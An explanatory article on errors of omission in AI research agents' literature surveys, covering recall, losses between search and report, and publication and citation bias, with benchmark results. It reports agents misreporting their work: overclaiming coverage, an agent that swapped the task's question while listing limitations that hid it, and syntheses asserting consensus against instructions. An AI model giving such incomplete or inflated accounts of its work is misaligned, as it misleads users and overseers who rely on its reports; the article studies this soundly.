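# Errors of omission in AI agents' literature reviews and research surveys

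## What counts as an omission in a research survey

A research survey, or literature review, gathers the published work on a question and reports what it shows as a whole. An omission is relevant material that the task called for but the survey left out, such as a source, a contrary finding or a part of the question. Omissions differ from errors of commission, which are false statements, and a survey can have large omissions even if every sentence in it is true. Reviewers in medicine and library science have worked on omissions for decades. The problem now also concerns AI products that write surveys on request, such as the research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

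An omission can make an answer incomplete and can also distort the facts that remain. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's answer to a question about how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The answer gave a place and a year and mentioned that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. The expert who checked it called it "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main early test, which had provided most of the lessons that improved the array. The expert also marked an error of chronology that the system's developer had missed.

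### From a question to a report

A research agent is a language model that searches, opens and reads sources over many steps and then writes a cited report, a process usually called deep research. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with four components. The agent splits the question into smaller ones, retrieves and filters material on each, updates and prunes a working memory, and writes an answer with citations. A separate survey with the same main title, *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds a stage between planning and searching, in which the agent turns each subgoal of its plan into search queries. A subgoal missing from the plan therefore gets no queries of its own.

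Once results come back, the agent screens them for sources that meet the inclusion rules. It then reads some of those sources, in whole or in part, and takes notes.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes the process formally. At step *t*, the agent has a research state, *s*(*t*−1), made up of the current plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate notes. It picks one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), and the output updates the state to *s*(*t*). After the last step, *T*, the agent writes the report from *s*(*T*). A paper can therefore reach the report only through the final state, unless the model recalls it from training. If no query returned the paper, or the agent skipped it in a list of results, or it dropped out of the notes, the report will omit it and the text will not show that anything is missing.

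Medicine has a stricter procedure, the systematic review. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) define it in *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that prepares reviews of health evidence. Reviewers set their inclusion rules beforehand and try to collate all the evidence that fits them, using explicit methods that they document in advance in a protocol. Cochrane (2024) bases the rules on the review question's population, intervention, comparison and outcomes, plus the types of study that count, and treats setting them in advance as one of the features that distinguish a systematic review from a narrative one. Elsewhere in the handbook, Cochrane explains that reviewers work this way because ad hoc searching and selection lead to bias. A full review often takes more than two years after the reviewers publish the protocol. A research agent may also begin with a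 plan, but Zhang and colleagues describe plans that adapt along the way, and unless the user insists, the agent need not settle its inclusion rules before it sees the search results.

### Recall, precision and the missing denominator

Two ratios describe how well a search has done:

recall = relevant sources found ÷ all relevant sources in existence

precision = relevant sources found ÷ all sources found

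Medical writers usually call recall sensitivity. Both ratios apply just as well to the list of sources in a finished report.

The following invented example, used from here on, shows how far apart precision and recall can be. A user asks a research agent about a medical treatment, and the question has four subquestions: whether the treatment works, for which patients, at what dose, and with what side effects. The agent's report cites 60 papers, all of them relevant, but 100 relevant papers exist. Precision is 60/60, or 100%, and recall is 60/100, or 60%. The other 40 papers are among 10,000 candidate records (database entries, typically a title and an abstract) that the agent never read. A reader who checks a few of the citations will find each one sound and relevant, but cannot learn from this check that 100 relevant papers exist.

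*A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that broad search terms catch more of the relevant studies but also many irrelevant ones, while a few narrow terms miss studies described vaguely or in other words. In the example, only one unread record in 250 is relevant. The 2008 edition of the Cochrane handbook, quoted in UC Davis Library's *Searching systematically*, gives two abstracts a minute as a conservative reading rate. At that rate, a person would need about 83 hours to read the 10,000 records, or roughly two hours for each additional relevant paper. Software reads faster, but someone still has to decide whether another hour of reading is worthwhile.

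Precision is easy to measure. A reviewer reads a random sample of the results, and if 5 records in 100 are relevant, precision is about 5%. Recall is harder to measure because its denominator is the full set of relevant work, which nobody has. Lagisz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who already knew every relevant study would have no reason to search for them. Reviewers can only estimate recall indirectly, most often by checking how many sources the search finds from a reference set, a list of relevant sources that is usually incomplete.

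A published review with a hand-built list of sources is about the closest one can get to a known total of relevant articles against which to measure recall. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used a review based on 102 articles about the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. In July and August 2026, the researchers asked five AI tools to find the peer-reviewed literature that mentions the phrase. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, named the most, with 42 of the 102 articles, a recall of 41%. Claude's web interface, running Claude Opus 5, named 7. Together, the five tools named 57, or 56%. Gemini Deep Research, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported 35 articles but named only 16 of them, so its recall could be anywhere from 16% to 34%. Codex found 82 articles with a university library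 login, so these figures measure access as much as skill, and each tool searched only one topic.

The 102 articles are also not the whole literature on this kind of weather, because the original reviewers searched for the exact phrase and missed any article that described the pattern under another name. The number of results also depended on the database. Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which covers full text, returned 183. If the reviewers had used only Web of Science, their reference set could have held at most 11 articles, and an agent that found just those 11 would have scored 100% recall.

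### Missing sources, counterevidence and subquestions

The clearest omission is a missing source, a relevant study that the report does not cite. Only four of the 102 Spanish plume articles are specifically about the plume. One of those four, a 1998 study of storm systems over the United Kingdom, was missing from every list of named articles that the five tools produced.

Counterevidence means findings that weaken or contradict a report's conclusion, and a report can omit it even when the tool has every source. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles and asked for a critical synthesis. When describing where the literature agrees, all three wrote with more confidence than the articles support. One asserted "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. One of the three also described the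 plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, but the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism puts warm, *dry* air above a moist layer. All three syntheses cited that paper, so checking their reference lists would not have revealed the omission. This is also partly an error of commission, as it is whenever a report draws a conclusion that the omitted finding would have overturned.

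A skipped subquestion is a part of the task that the report never answers. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents with around 20 scoring criteria per task, describes fluent summaries that address the broad topic but omit entities, figures, dates or edge cases that the user requested. Because these summaries are coherent, the reader may not notice that a requested item is missing.

In the invented example, an agent with 60% recall could have covered the four subquestions evenly or missed one entirely. Suppose that 25 of the 100 papers bear on each subquestion. The agent might have found 15 papers on each, which would leave a thinner account of everything. Or it might have found 20 each on effectiveness, patients and dose, and none on side effects. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the treatment could perhaps work with the thinner account, but not with the one that lacks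 side effects. Recall would also be 60% whether the 40 missing papers mostly confirmed the report's conclusion or mostly contradicted it.

These omissions can overlap, since one missing paper may have been both the only contrary finding and the only source on side effects. Recording them separately is still useful because they need different repairs. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) uses instructions for diagnosing whether the agent behind a faulty report missed the right sources, found them but extracted too little, or left out an entire sub-topic. The agent needs to search again if it missed a source, and reread the source if it extracted too little. If a whole sub-topic is absent, the agent probably has to go back to its plan.

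### When leaving a source out is right

Every useful survey leaves some sources out, so an omission is an error only relative to the question, the report's stated scope and how its reader will use it. For example, the original reviewers classed 18 of the 102 Spanish plume articles as substantial, meaning that the plume was the subject or an integral part of the argument. The other 84 mention it in passing. The three tools that wrote syntheses had all the articles and were instructed to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions, so a failed search does not explain why they left any article uncited.

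| Tool and model | Articles cited | Share of all 102 cited | Share of the 18 substantial articles cited | Substantial articles as a share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 27 | 26% | 72% | 48% |
| NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) | 41 | 40% | 89% | 39% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 79 | 77% | 100% | 23% |

Codex left out 75 articles. Seventy of them were passing mentions, which are reasonable to drop for a reader who wants to understand the weather pattern, so for that reader only the other five are real omissions. The original review's purpose was to trace how meteorologists have used and misused the term, and for a reader with that purpose the 70 are also evidence. Claude Code missed none of the 18 substantial articles, but it did so by citing most of what it had, so its reader must pick them out from among 61 others. Of the two experts who rated the syntheses, one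 ranked Claude Code's first and the other preferred Codex's.

Leaving out material that the task excludes is not an omission. For example, *LifeSearch* includes questions with a cutoff date, and one failure it records is that agents use figures from after that date.

The stated scope is somewhat less trustworthy, though, if the agent wrote it last. If the agent in the invented example had found no papers on side effects, it could have described its report as a survey of effectiveness, patients and dose, and the omission would have looked like a choice. This is a good reason to adopt the practice, used in medical reviews, of setting the inclusion rules before the search. A scope set in advance also limits what the report may conclude. A survey of trials in adults can properly leave out every trial in children, but then it doesn't support the conclusion that the treatment is safe for everyone.

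### Omissions that the report does not disclose

An undisclosed gap is an omission that the agent doesn't mention in its report. Disclosing a gap doesn't fill it, so recall in the example stays at 60% either way. But a reader who knows that the survey has nothing on side effects can look for that research elsewhere.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an example from a data analysis task rather than a literature survey. The task called for a measure of prediction error, but the agent, running the model glm-5.2, instead built a model of technology adoption in small firms. The resulting ranking of barriers followed directly from weights the agent had set by hand. The five limitations listed in its report could make it look candid, but they omitted the most important one, that the agent had replaced the question.

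An overclaim is a statement that work was done or that coverage was complete when the agent's own record shows otherwise. The agent in the example leaves a gap undisclosed if it doesn't mention the 10,000 unread records, and it overclaims if it writes that it reviewed all the available literature. Both are harder to catch than a false sentence because, according to an argument reported in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a reviewer can check only for items it can name.

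The agent can disclose only what it knows. It can't list the 40 papers it never found or report that there are 40, but it can report which databases it searched and with what queries, that 10,000 candidate records remain unread, and which of the four subquestions it failed to answer.

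## Where sources are lost between the search and the final report

A relevant paper appears in a research agent's report only if a database holds it, a query matches it, the ranking puts it high enough for the agent to see, the agent selects it during screening, and the agent then writes about it. A fix for one of these five stages may not recover papers lost at another. For example, a larger database won't help if the agent retrieved a paper and then dropped it.

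Suppose a small trial of the treatment in the invented example reported dizziness in older patients. If the trial appeared only in a conference volume that the agent's database doesn't cover, no query will return it. If the database does hold the trial, its abstract may use the drug's brand name, or the words "adverse events" where the agent searched for "side effects". Even when a query matches, the trial may rank 600th in the results, and the agent may read only the first 200. If the agent does see the record, it judges from the title and abstract whether the trial meets the inclusion rules, and it may exclude the trial because the abstract doesn't give the patients' ages. The agent can also read the trial in full and then leave it out of the report. Azime, Belay and Tonja (2025), in *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research*, observed that in early 2025 Google's Deep Research went through many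 relevant sources but often didn't mention them in its report.

### How the losses multiply

Each stage passes on a share of the papers that survived the stage before, so the shares multiply:

recall of the report = share indexed × share retrieved × share screened in × share written up

"Retrieved" here covers both matching and ranking, which few tests separate.

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) provides counts that allow most of this calculation for a real product. Elicit is an AI research assistant that finds and screens papers for literature reviews. Between 24 February and 11 March 2025, Lau and Golder gave it the questions behind four completed reviews. For each question, Elicit selected the 500 records it ranked most relevant from Semantic Scholar, a database of over 126 million papers. It then screened them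 against inclusion rules that the researchers had adjusted to match the original review. Lau and Golder traced what happened to every study the original reviewers had included.

| Review topic | Studies in the original review | Not in Semantic Scholar | In the database but not retrieved | Retrieved but excluded | Included by Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 5 | 26 | 11 | 14 |
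| Physical activity programmes | 50 | 5 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 32 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 0 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 195 | 15 | 76 | 34 | 70 |

Semantic Scholar held 180 of the 195 studies, Elicit retrieved 104 of those 180, and it screened in 70 of the 104:

180/195 × 104/180 × 70/104 ≈ 0.92 × 0.58 × 0.67 ≈ 0.36

Elicit ended with only 36% of all the studies, although no single stage lost more than 42% of those that reached it. The test stopped at screening, so any omissions in a written report would add to these losses. Improving retrieval, the weakest stage, would help most. If Elicit had retrieved every study in the database and screened them equally well, it would have included about 62% of the total, compared with 53% if it had perfectly screened the studies it did retrieve and 39% if its database had been complete.

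Lau and Golder report an average sensitivity (recall) of 39.5% for Elicit and 94.5% for the original searches. The Elicit average is slightly above 36% because it weights the four reviews equally and includes a few eligible studies that Elicit found but the original reviewers had missed. The original searches were almost certain to score high because the reference set consisted of the original reviewers' own inclusions plus those few additions. Any study that both Elicit and the original searches missed lowers neither figure.

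Of the 76 studies that the database held and Elicit failed to retrieve, 51 were open access, so paywalls don't explain most of the search losses. In the breast reconstruction review, however, only 7 of 21 were open access. Sensitivity ranged by topic from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment. Lau and Golder suggest that a drug review has sharper inclusion rules than a public health review, which would make its studies easier to recognise.

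Some of the 34 exclusions look arbitrary. Elicit often gave uncertainty as a reason, for instance about the participants' age range or the publication year, which a human reviewer could usually settle by opening the paper. It excluded one study that met every inclusion rule because the study scored 4.8 and the cut-off was "greater than 4.8", yet it included other studies with the same score. It also treated two copies of the same paper as different studies, excluding one and including the other.

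These findings describe Elicit as it was in early 2025, possibly running an old model. Lau and Golder name GPT-3 as the model behind it, but their source is a 2023 product review. Soon after launching its systematic review feature in February 2025, Elicit put the share of papers it correctly screened in at 94%, compared with 67% in Lau and Golder's counts. In May 2026, Elicit reported 95% recall for search, 97% for abstract screening and 99% for full-text screening, in tests using 994 Cochrane reviews. If those stages ran in sequence, about 91% of the relevant studies would remain.

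The search test was easier than Lau and Golder's in at least two ways. According to Elicit, the 95% comes from a single search for each of 888 Cochrane reviews. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, an abstract on the website of the health economics society ISPOR, appears to describe the same test, since it also covers 888 Cochrane reviews. Each query was the title of the finished review, written by people who already knew which studies the review contained. The test also counted only studies with a working DOI (a permanent identifier for online publications), and studies without one are probably older or more obscure. Elicit now gathers up to 40,000 papers for a review, compared with 500 in the version Lau and Golder tested. The product has very likely improved a good deal, but it is unclear how much of the jump comes from the easier test.

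### Losses after the search

In the Elicit comparison, most of the missing studies were lost during the search. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) found that the larger loss came after the search. They built a benchmark from 422 meta-analyses (reviews that statistically combine the results of several studies) and set aside 86 for testing. About 50 annotators picked the 422 from 34,375 candidates in Nature Portfolio journals and recorded each one's question, inclusion rules and list of included studies. The researchers then matched the listed titles to records in PubMed, a database of medical literature, and used the matched articles as the reference set, with an average of 19.5 for each test question. The AI systems had to find these articles in a fixed collection of 140,585 PubMed records, many of which were close to the topic but not on the original reviewers' lists.

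The best search method was a retriever the researchers had trained on the other meta-analyses. Its top 200 records contained 91.7% of the reference articles, or about 17 relevant articles among 183 others, while its top 20 contained only 53.5%. In the simplest setup, a model received all 200 titles and abstracts and the inclusion rules in one prompt, then wrote a report naming the studies it included. DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed 51.2% of the reference articles, GLM-5.1 51.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%.

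Xie and colleagues also tested systems that run their own searches. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, retrieved 72.3% of the reference articles and listed 30.3%. The researchers' own system, ProtoMA, screens each retrieved record before writing. It retrieved 79.3% and listed 39.3%. The table also includes experiments in which the researchers placed the reference articles first in every set of search results, or supplied only those articles.

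| Setup (all with GPT-5.4) | Never retrieved | Retrieved but not listed | Listed in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over 200 records | 8.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| One pass, reference articles first | 0% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| One pass, reference articles only | 0% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| ProtoMA | 20.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | 27.7% | 42.0% | 30.3% |
| GPT-Researcher, reference articles first | 6.4% | 44.7% | 48.8% |

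In every setup, at least 40% of the reference articles reached the system but not its report. A perfect search made almost no difference to the one-pass reports. GPT-Researcher gained from better search results, but only up to about the level of the one-pass reports. An agent with poor recall may therefore need a better search first, but beyond some point more searching only adds to the articles it leaves out.

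The result with only reference articles is the most striking because the model had nothing to reject. Eight of the 86 reports listed no studies, and the other 78 listed only about 53% of the reference articles on average. The prompts didn't limit the list's length. When the researchers put the reference articles first and mechanically took the top 12 records, they got 74.4% of the reference articles, far more than GPT-5.4 listed from the same ranking.

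It is less clear why the models left so much out. They may have applied the inclusion rules too strictly, or they may have named only a few representative studies, as in an ordinary summary. There is some evidence for strictness. GPT-Researcher listed only 5.5 articles per report, and 76.7% of them were in the reference set. When the researchers withheld the original inclusion rules and let it write its own, recall rose from 30.3% to 35.8% and precision fell to 71.4%. In ProtoMA, every article that passed screening reached the final list, so the whole 40.0% loss happened at screening. But ProtoMA showed the model only the first 500 characters of each abstract at that stage, so the pipeline's design caused some of the loss.

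The omissions were also partly haphazard. Xie and colleagues compared twelve combinations of system and retriever, and 75.7% of the reference articles appeared in at least one report, while the best single result was 51.2%. Running several systems and merging their lists would recover many of the articles that any one system misses, but it would also add more wrong inclusions to check.

The reference sets are incomplete. Title matching linked only 67.7% of the listed studies in the test reviews to PubMed records, and the original reviewers had also searched other databases, trial registries and conference proceedings. The sets probably leave out many of the studies that are hardest to find, so the 91.7% doesn't measure recall for everything the reviewers included. The scoring also assumes the published list is correct, although the reviewers may have missed eligible studies or included doubtful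 ones. The reviewers could consult full texts, while the one-pass models saw titles and abstracts, so some of the models' omissions may have been reasonable given the information they had. Incomplete matching can't explain the 48.0%, since every article in that experiment was on the original reviewers' list.

*MetaSyn* also makes searching look easier than it is. Its collection is about a thousandth the size of Semantic Scholar, and the researchers built it largely from searches for the studies the systems later had to find. This probably explains much of the difference from the Elicit comparison.

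### How much a longer search recovers

*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested only the search step, on a collection of on the order of a million preprints in computer science and other fields. Seven models used the same two tools, one to search the collection and one to find a paper's references and the papers that cite it. Each model had up to 15 rounds, with five tool calls per round, for each of 100 computer science queries. Doctoral researchers had revised the queries and checked the answer sets.

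GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with a recall of 0.648 on the 94 queries it completed. It made 64.3 tool calls per query and gathered about 1,095 candidate papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.415 with 32.4 calls and 419 candidates. The number of calls alone doesn't explain the lead, because DeepSeek-v4-Pro made 60.6 and reached only 0.357. GPT-5.6 Sol's search queries averaged three words, compared with five for Gemini, and each of its searches turned up 17 new candidates, compared with Gemini's 7. Pan and colleagues think that short queries in varied wordings may explain some of the difference.

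More searches can also return papers the agent has already found. In a sample of 12 *MetaSyn* questions, GPT-Researcher's 13 searches per question returned 260 records, of which only about 48 were distinct. Stopping too early is a separate cause of low recall, but an agent gains little from continuing if its searches keep returning the same papers.

Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage came from papers far down its ranking. Within the first 50 results, its recall was 0.334 and Gemini's was 0.296. An agent that wrote its report from those 50 papers would lose nearly half of the relevant papers GPT-5.6 Sol had found. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because some queries have more than 50 relevant papers.

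GPT-5.6 Sol's recall also varied with the type of query. It was 0.817 for queries that named a dataset or an experimental setting, but 0.405 for queries that limited what to include. One of the full benchmark's 1,111 queries was for papers on remote but not local replication of data. Three specialised search agents found none of its eight answers, apparently because they treated the excluded concept as a keyword. The best of those agents, PaperScout, had a recall of 0.352 on the full benchmark, compared with 0.096 for Google Scholar. These two figures aren't comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.648, which came from a different set of queries.

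The *ScholarQuest* answer sets depend on titles, abstracts and metadata, so they may lack papers that are relevant only for something in their body text. Recall measured against a more complete set might well be lower.

### Which papers go missing most often

Papers that describe their subject in unexpected words are among the most likely to be lost. In *MetaSyn*, the best retriever's top 100 records contained fewer than 30% of the reference articles for two of the test questions. One was about how women take part in delivering water, sanitation and hygiene programmes, a role that titles seldom mention. The other was about salt intake and combined three different study designs, which the queries and abstracts expressed only weakly.

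Following citations helps with this problem because a paper can cite relevant work regardless of that work's wording. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) describes a pipeline that reads a whole paper, writes search queries from it and then follows citation links. Its recall was about ten times that of a plain keyword search on a benchmark of 250 papers. But the score may overstate the benefit of following citations, because the paper also shows that human reference lists contain many citations unrelated to the topic, such as software credits, which a topic search would not be expected to find.

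AI tools also miss many papers that software can't open or search. Al Kalbani and colleagues found that the library login helped Claude Code even more than Codex, raising its count of Spanish plume articles from 15 to 79. The tools can miss free articles too. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so without the login it found none of the society's 11 articles, while Codex, which wasn't blocked, found 8. The publisher Wiley offers the text of older issues of the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, which can't be searched for words. The five tools together found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from before 2005, compared with 7 of 11 from the same period in other journals. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), which reports lessons from an experiment with such reviews, adds that relying on papers accessible online tends to exclude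 books and book chapters.

Academica's *Gen AI’s production of “missing-middle” literature reviews harms research* summarises an opinion piece in which Mya Poe and Dylan Dryer argue that AI tools can't access many papers published between the 1990s and the early 2020s. The Spanish plume results partly support this. The five tools found 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. Access explains the pattern well for Codex, which found 72% of the articles from before 2000 and 74% of those from 2020 onward once it had a login. For Claude Code the gap remained, at 39% and 93%.

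New papers can be dropped even after the search has found them. Codex had the full text of all 102 articles, but its synthesis favoured older work. Of the 14 articles that use the plume as an integral part of their argument, it cited seven of the eight published before 2020 but only two of the six published since. These are small numbers from a single run. Papers only weeks old could plausibly be missed too, since a database may not have added them yet and no other paper's reference list leads to them, but these tests did not measure that risk.

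Little-cited papers are at a disadvantage when a model supplies references itself. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references produced by several models. Among those that existed, the median citation count ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, while typical papers in the same fields had 50 to 100 citations. At least 90% of the references from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano were open access, compared with roughly half of the published literature.

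A search tool can weaken or strengthen this preference. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated authors choosing references from a search engine's suggestions, which in the main setup were the 20 most cited matches. Replacing these with random suggestions reduced the concentration of citations more than hiding citation counts from the models did, so the ranking seems to have mattered more than the models' own preferences. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), human researchers who used language models cited newer and less-cited work, and more books. This was the opposite of the expected bias, although not every effect was statistically significant in all three preprint archives. These researchers chose their own references, so the result is weak evidence about an agent working alone.

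Reviews can also omit heavily cited authors. Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026), in *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, write 20 reviews about AI in education. One review, on ethics and algorithmic bias, cited nothing by Wayne Holmes or Ryan Baker, whose work the raters considered essential. The researchers suspect this happened because all the papers came from two open sources, Semantic Scholar and arXiv.

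There is little direct evidence about less-cited regions. Azime and colleagues asked OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research tools to survey research on language technology for Ethiopian, Nigerian and Kenyan languages, and compared the results with published surveys. Both tools scored below average at identifying the more valuable work, and ordinary Google searches gave broader and more recent coverage. But each tool produced only three reports, the researchers rated the reports themselves, and one researcher had led the Ethiopian survey used for comparison. In *Deep Research Agents*, Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue that agents may favour English-language publications from Western countries because these dominate the internet, but they don't measure the effect.

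The evidence of bias by an author's gender or ethnicity is weaker still. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious venues. Biases by gender, ethnicity and country were less pronounced than in human citations, and in some cases the models slightly corrected them.

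## How leaving out contrary findings changes a conclusion

Research agents tend to miss contrary findings more often than supportive ones, so a report can support a false conclusion even when every sentence in it is true and correctly cited. If the missed papers were a random sample of the literature, the conclusion would be less precise but not biased.

Suppose that five equally precise studies measure how well the treatment in the invented example works, on a scale where zero means no effect. They find effects of 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.00 and −0.05. If the report cites only the first three, the mean effect is

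(0.40 + 0.35 + 0.30) ÷ 3 = 0.35

With all five, it is

(0.40 + 0.35 + 0.30 + 0.00 − 0.05) ÷ 5 = 0.20

The omission also hides disagreement among the studies. Two of the five found essentially no benefit, but the first three have such similar results that "trials consistently find a benefit" seems a fair summary when only those are included. If each study has a standard error of 0.10, the first three give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.46, which excludes the mean of all five. A standard method that allows for the disagreement among all five gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.38.

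Low recall alone doesn't produce this error. A report that left out the 0.40 and the 0.00 would also cite three studies of five, and its mean would be exactly 0.20. For equally weighted studies,

error in the mean = share left out × (mean of the studies included − mean of those left out)

which here is 0.4 × (0.35 + 0.025) = 0.15. An agent can therefore omit a good deal of work that agrees with the rest at little cost to its conclusion.

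Leaving out contrary findings changes the conclusion more if a reader only counts positive and null results. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* (Bishop, 2019) starts from even odds that an effect is real and assumes that tests detect a real effect 80% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. Each positive result then multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05 = 16, and each null result multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Three positive and three null results make the odds about 38 to 1 in favour of the effect. Adding four unreported null results would make them about 13 to 1 against.

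*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that citation checks treat support from a text as if it were support from scientific consensus, though the text may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Bishop gives the example of a 2013 paper that said MRI studies find a smaller vermis, a part of the cerebellum, in autistic children. The one study it cited had found a smaller vermis only relative to the size of the whole cerebellum. A meta-analysis of 16 MRI studies included five that had found a larger cerebellum in autism and one that had found a smaller one.

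### One-sidedness that the agent inherits

Some contrary findings are missing from the literature before the agent starts searching because of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive results more often than null ones. *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* describes an analysis of 1,915 articles on markers that might predict how a cancer will develop. More than 90% reported a positive correlation, and fewer than 1.5% contained purely negative data. Some of these markers surely work, so the 90% doesn't measure the bias, but it is hard to believe that so few attempts failed.

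Even when null results are published, later authors cite them less, which is known as citation bias. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examined the claim that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discuss the claim and the 675 citations behind their statements. Four of the papers reported experiments that supported the claim, and six reported experiments that weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments.

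The quality of the evidence doesn't seem to explain why the critical papers were neglected. All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the critical papers, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients and reported no affected muscle fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the others. Their source doesn't explain the neglect either, since the laboratory behind the supportive papers also produced two of the critical ones. Later papers left out the critical data without rebutting them. When Greenberg simulated a network in which authors also acknowledged the critical findings, five of the six neglected papers became authorities on the subject.

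Reviews made the bias worse, because about 95% of the citation chains supporting the claim ran through four reviews by the same research group. Some papers also cited contrary work but misreported its findings. Three cited a study as confirming the claim, although the study had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

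Other medical literatures show the same pattern. According to *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke*, researchers cited trials that found a benefit from the clot-dissolving drug tPA more than three times as often as neutral trials and nearly ten times as often as negative ones, though the comparison covered only eight trials. For bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting no harm. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies in which a paper questioning whether a type of lung surgery works received only two citations. These examples may overstate the usual size of the bias, because research on citation bias can also be cited selectively. Bishop says she would almost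 certainly not have cited Greenberg's study if it had found no difference.

Publication bias and citation bias compound each other. Bishop reproduces an analysis of antidepressant trials that started from a registry and so included unpublished trials. Nearly all the positive trials were published, but only half of those with null results were. Some of the published null trials reported their results selectively or gave them a positive spin, and later papers cited the null trials less. As a rough illustration, if there are 50 positive and 50 null trials, and journals publish all the positive ones and half of the null ones, 67% of the published trials are positive. If the positive ones also get 1.5 times as many citations, and an agent finds papers in proportion to their citations, 75% of what it finds will be positive.

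An agent that relies on published papers inherits publication bias no matter what it searches for. It inherits citation bias only if its methods depend on citations, which is partly a design choice. Following reference lists can find papers that use unexpected wording, but in Greenberg's network it would have led mostly to the supportive experiments. Publication bias may also affect what a model learns in training. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes testing this by checking whether models make larger errors in medical fields where published success rates exceed those in trial registries, but it doesn't report doing so.

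### One-sidedness that the agent adds

The wording of a question can lead an agent to leave out contrary findings. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several public AI tools on 168 debate questions and reported the results as of 27 August 2025. It counted an answer as one-sided unless the answer contained at least one statement for and one against the position implied by the question. The share of one-sided answers was 54.7% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 63.1% for both You.com's and Perplexity's, 80.1% for Gemini's and 94.8% for Copilot's Think Deeper mode. With ordinary web search, GPT-5's share was 69.7%, so the longer research process helped somewhat.

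One of the questions behind these percentages was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a tool that answers with a list of reasons has done what the user literally asked. However, the measure is also lenient, since a single contrary sentence makes an answer two-sided. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to opposite versions of the same debate, so users could reach opposite conclusions depending on how they asked. Wording has a similar effect on questions that have a known answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that models answering health questions from retrieved documents were right most often when the wording presupposed the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it presupposed a wrong answer.

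A more recent experiment, *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), shows where the contrary evidence gets lost. It used collections of 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each agent could search or open documents up to eight times. It received either a plain question, such as who wrote a certain book of tables, or the same question from a user who suggested a wrong answer, said they believed it but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The experiment compared the two versions on about 200 collections per model. The table shows the drops, in percentage points, that followed the wrong suggestion for the six models it harmed.

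| Model | Correct answers | Runs in which a search returned counterevidence | Runs in which the agent opened counterevidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

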